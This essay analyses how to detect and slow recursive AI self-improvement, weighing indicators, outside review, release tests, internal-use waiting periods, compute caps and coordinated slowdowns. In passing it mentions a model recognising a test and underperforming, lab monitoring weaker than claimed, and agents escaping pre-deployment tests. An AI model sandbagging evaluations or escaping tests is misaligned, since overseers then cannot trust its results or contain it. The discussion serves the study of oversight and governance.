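In year 2 the score rises twice as fast as before, entirely because of chips. The company's models appear to be taking off, but its algorithms improve no faster than in year 1. Year 3 is the year to worry about, because efficiency doubles three times without any growth in training compute. Yet the score rises more slowly that year, so a newspaper might well report a slowdown.

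Chan and colleagues' metric for compute efficiency would catch both errors. It measures how much less compute a lab needs each year to reach the same performance, and Chan and colleagues would like it measured for both training and running models. Burtsev defines research capability in a similar way, as the fall in the lowest cost of doing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, at fixed prices. This definition excludes gains from cheaper chips or from spending more to let a model think longer. A model could still become cheap to run because its developer spent far more on training it, so training costs need a separate check.

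Even year 3 doesn't prove self-improvement, because the lab may have used many more chips for experiments that year, or its staff may have finally understood an idea they had long been working on. Telling these explanations apart requires the spending data that Cunningham and colleagues want, and preferably a comparison between teams with and without the newest model.

Year 2 was a false alarm about the lab's software loop, but it may have been real feedback in the economy as a whole if earlier models earned the money for the chips.

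Other indicators go wrong in similar ways.

| Indicator | Boundary | False alarm | Missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on AI-research tasks | Model | Answers leaked into the training data | The model recognises the test and does worse |
| Pace compared with a past year | Lab | People found a better method | The pace is below the threshold but each round's gain is larger |
| Share of research that AI leads | Lab | AI took over many minor tasks | A few decisive ideas from AI hardly change the share |
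| Compute's share of spending | Lab | Chips became more expensive | Chips became cheaper as the lab used more of them |
| Gap between leaders and followers | Ecosystem | Followers caught up by buying chips | Gains amplify while the gap stays the same |
| World's stock of AI chips | Economy | Investors are paying in advance for demand that may not come | Software accelerates on existing chips |

### How much outsiders can check

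METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a good test of how much an outsider can establish about a single lab. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reassurance is likely to expire because capabilities will change if research accelerates. A conclusion that held in July could be out of date by the time a review appears in October. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods might have produced it in a more dangerous situation.

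The review also shows why access matters. Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Commercial secrecy is a reasonable motive for some redactions, here and in METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's pace, but readers can't tell whether a given redaction conceals a technique or a problem.

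AISI is a government body, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it depends on the companies' goodwill for that access, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri write has been under threat. AISI says that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers. A company can therefore decline to show AISI a model that it uses only for its own research. To trace gains across the whole field, AISI would need access to such models at several competing companies at once.

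## Which controls work at which boundary?

Noticing that a feedback loop is getting stronger only helps if someone can slow it down. Controls can do this by weakening the feedback inside a lab, lengthening the delay before an improvement returns as better research, reducing transfer between labs, or restricting outside inputs such as computing power. In Burtsev's basic model, only weaker feedback or weaker transfer can bring the reproduction number below 1. Longer delays and restricted inputs slow progress, but gains that were already amplifying keep amplifying.

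| Control | What it acts on | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before public release | Outsiders' access to a model | The lab's own use of the model |
| Ban on fully autonomous research | Feedback inside a lab | Research in which people still play some part |
| Waiting period before internal use | Delay | The strength of the feedback |
| Limits on publication or open weights | Transfer between labs | Feedback inside each lab |
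| Compute caps and export controls | Outside inputs | Better algorithms on existing chips |

### Red lines and release tests

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes five principles for American legislation on the most advanced AI, including a speed limit to prevent what he calls "full RSI". His definition, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), resembles Favaro and Clark's but adds that people would no longer understand the process. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of full RSI and that no company should do it.

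A rule against full RSI would be a red line, meaning a ban that holds whatever the benefits. It is easy to state, and it would give people a chance to catch a flaw before one model passed it to the next. But it would do little to prevent acceleration, because a lab could comply by having one person approve each step while the feedback grew stronger. A ban on all AI help would be too broad, because it would cover mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for such jobs for years.

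Tests before public release don't by themselves stop a developer from using a model to build the next one. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about twenty days (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Withdrawing a model from sale keeps it from customers and deprives rivals of a research tool, but the lab's internal feedback can continue.

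In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for independent examinations of models before both internal and external deployment, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. Amodei has since accepted much of this. He wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and the government to be able to block either step.

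### Rules on internal use

American state laws regulate developers' internal use of their models mainly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from this use and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. It does not give the state a general power to halt the work. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The effect of these laws depends heavily on how well officials check what companies tell them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing its law to matter well beyond the state.

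Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks. But most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests from which agents at both companies escaped. If they are right, a lab could use a model for months to build its successor before most of the Act applied.

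The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would go further than any of these laws. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and published a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. It could also require a given level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

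These powers would let a regulator act on the feedback inside a lab, which a release test can't do. But the bill has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times in that time.

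The other major bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, relies on independent organisations for testing and sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim (2026) argued in October, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was weaker still and could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Six weeks later, Amodei published an essay supporting a government power to block both releases and internal use, so lawmakers have reason to ask which position the company would lobby for.

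For now, most American limits on internal use are voluntary. In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. The White House has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Audits could help outsiders learn what happens inside the labs, but they slow a self-improvement loop only if somebody acts on the findings.

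### Six weeks and 14 days

Amodei's November essay also announced voluntary measures by Anthropic. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the time would go mainly towards protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

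Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who works there, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both assessments can be right because they concern different boundaries. Anthropic could lose much of its lead over its rivals, yet dangerous capabilities could arrive almost as soon, because its researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and other companies don't have to stop.

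The delay may also improve safety more than one would expect from two or three days. Better security makes it harder to steal the weights, and a theft would immediately give another organisation the model's capability. Extra time for alignment may be more useful before training begins than afterwards, when the company has a valuable new model and strong reasons to use it.

Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it substantially.

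He calls such a wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The comparison is slightly misleading, because a control rod lowers Yudkowsky's *k* by absorbing neutrons, whereas a waiting period mainly makes each round take longer, as delayed neutrons did in the 1942 pile.

With a reproduction number of 1.5 and the six-month delay that Burtsev assumes, an extra gain takes at least ten months to double. Adding 14 days to each round raises this to about eleven months, and adding 90 days raises it to about fifteen. A fixed wait slows the loop by a larger proportion when rounds are shorter. If automation cut the round to one month, adding 14 days would lengthen it by almost half, and adding 90 days would make it four times as long.

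These figures overstate the effect on a real lab because, as Gould and Bostock point out, its researchers can keep working during the wait with the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence, and Lifland reports the project's own estimates for two earlier milestones.

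| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
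| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates broadly agree, but they come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. All the postponements are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of RSI. Even if all work stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks.

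Lifland is more positive about the 14-day wait, which he calls non-negligible and useful practice for a longer one. He also says the estimates for 60 to 90 days generously assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might avoid it by improving its model in many small steps.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a way to close this gap. The lab would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, which would start the clock. Until the wait ended, the lab could use that version only for safety testing. It would have to compare each new version with the last model that had completed a wait, so small improvements would eventually add up to a covered one. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency,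 for example if a newly repaired model were needed to stop a harmful one.

annawang chose to let the lab keep training the model during the wait because a ban would encourage labs to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate for use as soon as the ban ended. This accumulation probably also explains why Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining gains so few days.

### Coordinated slowdowns

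One company's restraint has little effect on the ecosystem if its rivals continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and limits, and finally democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

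Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to show many of the failures researchers wanted to study, but today's models show plenty of them. This is a good argument for slowing down now, although it also implies that researchers need to keep their access to strong models during the slowdown.

Anthropic still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The company would make that judgment itself, under heavy commercial pressure. Short of a halt, he wants industry-wide limits, with government support and outside evaluators to verify them. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

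Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland thinks making it very small would take many. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland is right about the time needed, the United States could not slow down for long enough without either reaching an agreement with China or losing that lead.

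Even an agreement among American companies raises an antitrust problem. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to offer customers less, and a joint slowdown would make customers wait longer for better models. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

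In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law would avoid much of the antitrust difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government rather than a deal with its rivals. A company can also slow down independently, as Anthropic did, but then it alone bears the disadvantages.

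### Compute limits and export controls

Lifland prefers capping the computing power that companies use for AI research to blocking a model once it reaches a dangerous capability. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is, and chips are easier to count than ideas. But its effect on the feedback loop depends on where the boundary is.

In the earlier example with three economic channels, the core research loop had a strength of 0.6, and purchases of chips and data brought the total to 1.05. Freezing those purchases would cut the total back to 0.6, and progress would stop accelerating. If software feedback were above 1 on its own, the same freeze would slow research without ending the acceleration. A tight cap on experiments might still weaken the software loop if AI researchers could no longer test their ideas.

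When a control is imposed also matters. Burtsev simulates different amounts of computing capacity when software first becomes good enough for human-level AI. If the world has eight times the capacity that human-level AI requires, chips don't delay superintelligence. If it has twice the requirement, chips become the limit between human-level AI and superintelligence. If it has only three quarters of the requirement, chips delay both. These results assume that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing as human-level AI, a figure he chose for illustration. They suggest that a late cap on chip growth might have no effect for years if the existing stock were already large enough.

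Export controls restrict inputs for one group of countries. Amodei wants to keep them while seeking cooperation with China, because a larger American lead would give American companies more time to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills he supports for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If the controls worked but American companies used the extra lead to go faster, the bills would concentrate power further without making AI development safer.

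A compute cap would also be difficult to enforce. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of it. Senator Elizabeth Warren also challenged his earlier claim to have counted every chip that Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. A cap would rely on much the same records, so the case weakens the argument that chips are easy to track.

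### Should the leading lab give up its best model?

Jeremy Howard responded to the Fable 5 limits by proposing a very different control, in a thread that Willison quotes. He says the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. He claims that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing and that no dangerous imbalance of power would develop. He would rather open RSI up as widely as possible than slow it down, but he thinks a leading company that calls for a slowdown should restrict itself first.

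The frontier could still advance, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one and become the new leader. The old leader could then use the rival's model to overtake it. Progress would stop only if the followers couldn't catch up, and the small gaps between the leading companies suggest that they could.

The example of three labs that learn from one another gives a rough test. Each lab had a reproduction number of 0.6 and received 0.25 from each rival, so the network's number was 1.1. The figures that follow are illustrative, not estimates for real labs. If Howard's rule reduced the leader's internal feedback to zero and changed nothing else, the network's number would fall to about 0.98, and gains would slowly die out.

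But the proposal also gives the other labs access to the leader's best model. If this increased the leader's transfer to each of them from 0.25 to 0.4, the network's number would be about 1.04, which is lower than before the rule but still high enough for gains to amplify. The break-even point is 0.3, so even a modest increase in transfer would put the network back above the threshold.

The leader's internal feedback would probably not fall to zero either, since its staff could use an older model or a rival's. If it fell only by half, to 0.3, the network's number would be about 1.02 even without wider access. The rule would have to cut the leader's feedback by more than 70%, to less than 0.17, to bring the network's number below 1.

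Howard's rule works better against a takeoff inside one company than against one that runs through the whole field. Suppose most of the feedback were inside the leading lab, so that its own number were 1.05 instead of 0.6. The network's number would then start at about 1.32, and reducing the leader's internal feedback to zero would lower it to 0.98. Even with the extra transfer, it would fall to 1.04.

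Deciding which lab leads is also difficult in practice. The top American companies' scores in May were so close that their uncertainty ranges overlapped. A company could avoid the restriction by keeping its best model private or by releasing a version that scored just below a rival's. But the restriction would give labs less reason to race for first place, because the leader couldn't use its best model for research and would have to share it with rivals. The weaker incentive might slow the field more than the change in the matrix would, but it would also discourage labs from reporting their best results honestly.

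### Slowing the spread or preventing concentrated power

Secrecy is the opposite of Howard's proposal. Suppose the leader in the original example stops its rivals from learning anything from it but keeps learning from them. The network's reproduction number falls to 0.85, lower than under Howard's rule. But as gains circulate, the leader ends up with twice as much extra progress as each rival. The table compares this with other rules, again as an illustration.

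| Rule | Network's reproduction number | Leader's extra progress per unit at each rival |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| Leader gives up internal feedback | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| The same, with wider access for rivals | 1.04 | 0.5 |
| Leader keeps its discoveries secret | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| Every lab's internal feedback falls by a quarter | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The best case for slowing the spread is that no lab may be able to sustain an acceleration alone. If so, restrictions on publication, open weights and access to research tools might keep the whole field below the threshold. They would also leave governments with fewer developers to supervise. If a dangerous ability turns up after release, a developer can withdraw a model offered through its own service, but nobody can recall the copies of an open one.

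The best argument against slowing the spread is that one lab may be able to accelerate by itself. If the leader's own number is 1.05, cutting off its rivals doesn't bring it below 1. In that case, secrecy lets one company keep the gains and leaves outsiders without a comparable model to check its claims or defend themselves. Wider access is then a safeguard, even if it also speeds up the rest of the field.

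The wrong control could therefore make things worse, and the evidence on which situation applies is weak. The rough figure of 0.56, based on Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, suggests that no lab is yet above the threshold on its own, which favours limits on transfer. But plausible changes to the inputs put the figure above 1, and a lab could cross the threshold without an obvious change in its pace. Limits that make sense now could become dangerous if nobody reviews them as the leading labs' internal feedback grows.

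Amodei's "race to the top" strategy depends on companies publishing safety methods that others can adopt, but a lab could publish these and still withhold a technique that halves training costs. Safety and capabilities research overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher. Still, the case for sharing is much stronger for a test that detects sabotage than for a faster training routine.

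Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but objects to letting the company winning the race set the pace. When he wrote, Anthropic was preparing to go public and had reported two consecutive profitable quarters. Even if its leaders were sincere, they would have strong reasons to prefer limits that protected the company's position. Mowshowitz adds that a company trying to lead in both AI and safety pushes its rivals to race faster as well as to behave better.

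Lotz reports that Anthropic has paused model launches as a safety practice. These pauses limit the spread of dangerous abilities, but they also keep new research tools from everyone outside the company. The 14-day wait limits Anthropic's own use only briefly. If the company held back a model for three months, its researchers could use it to improve future models for about eleven weeks before outsiders got access. A longer launch delay therefore strengthens the case for a longer internal wait.

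Rules that restrict internal use at every leading lab avoid much of this conflict. In the table, reducing each lab's internal feedback by a quarter brings the network's number below 1 without giving the leader an advantage. Requiring human review of AI's contributions before they enter the next model might have this effect, though it would slow research. But if one of the three labs ignored the rule, the network's number would rise to just over 1, and that lab would pull ahead. The rule would need inspectors inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, and other countries with leading labs would need similar rules.

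Letting inspectors stop research would also concentrate power, this time in a government. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models, but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is still immature. He would still rather leave those judgements to the government than to companies that profit from going ahead.
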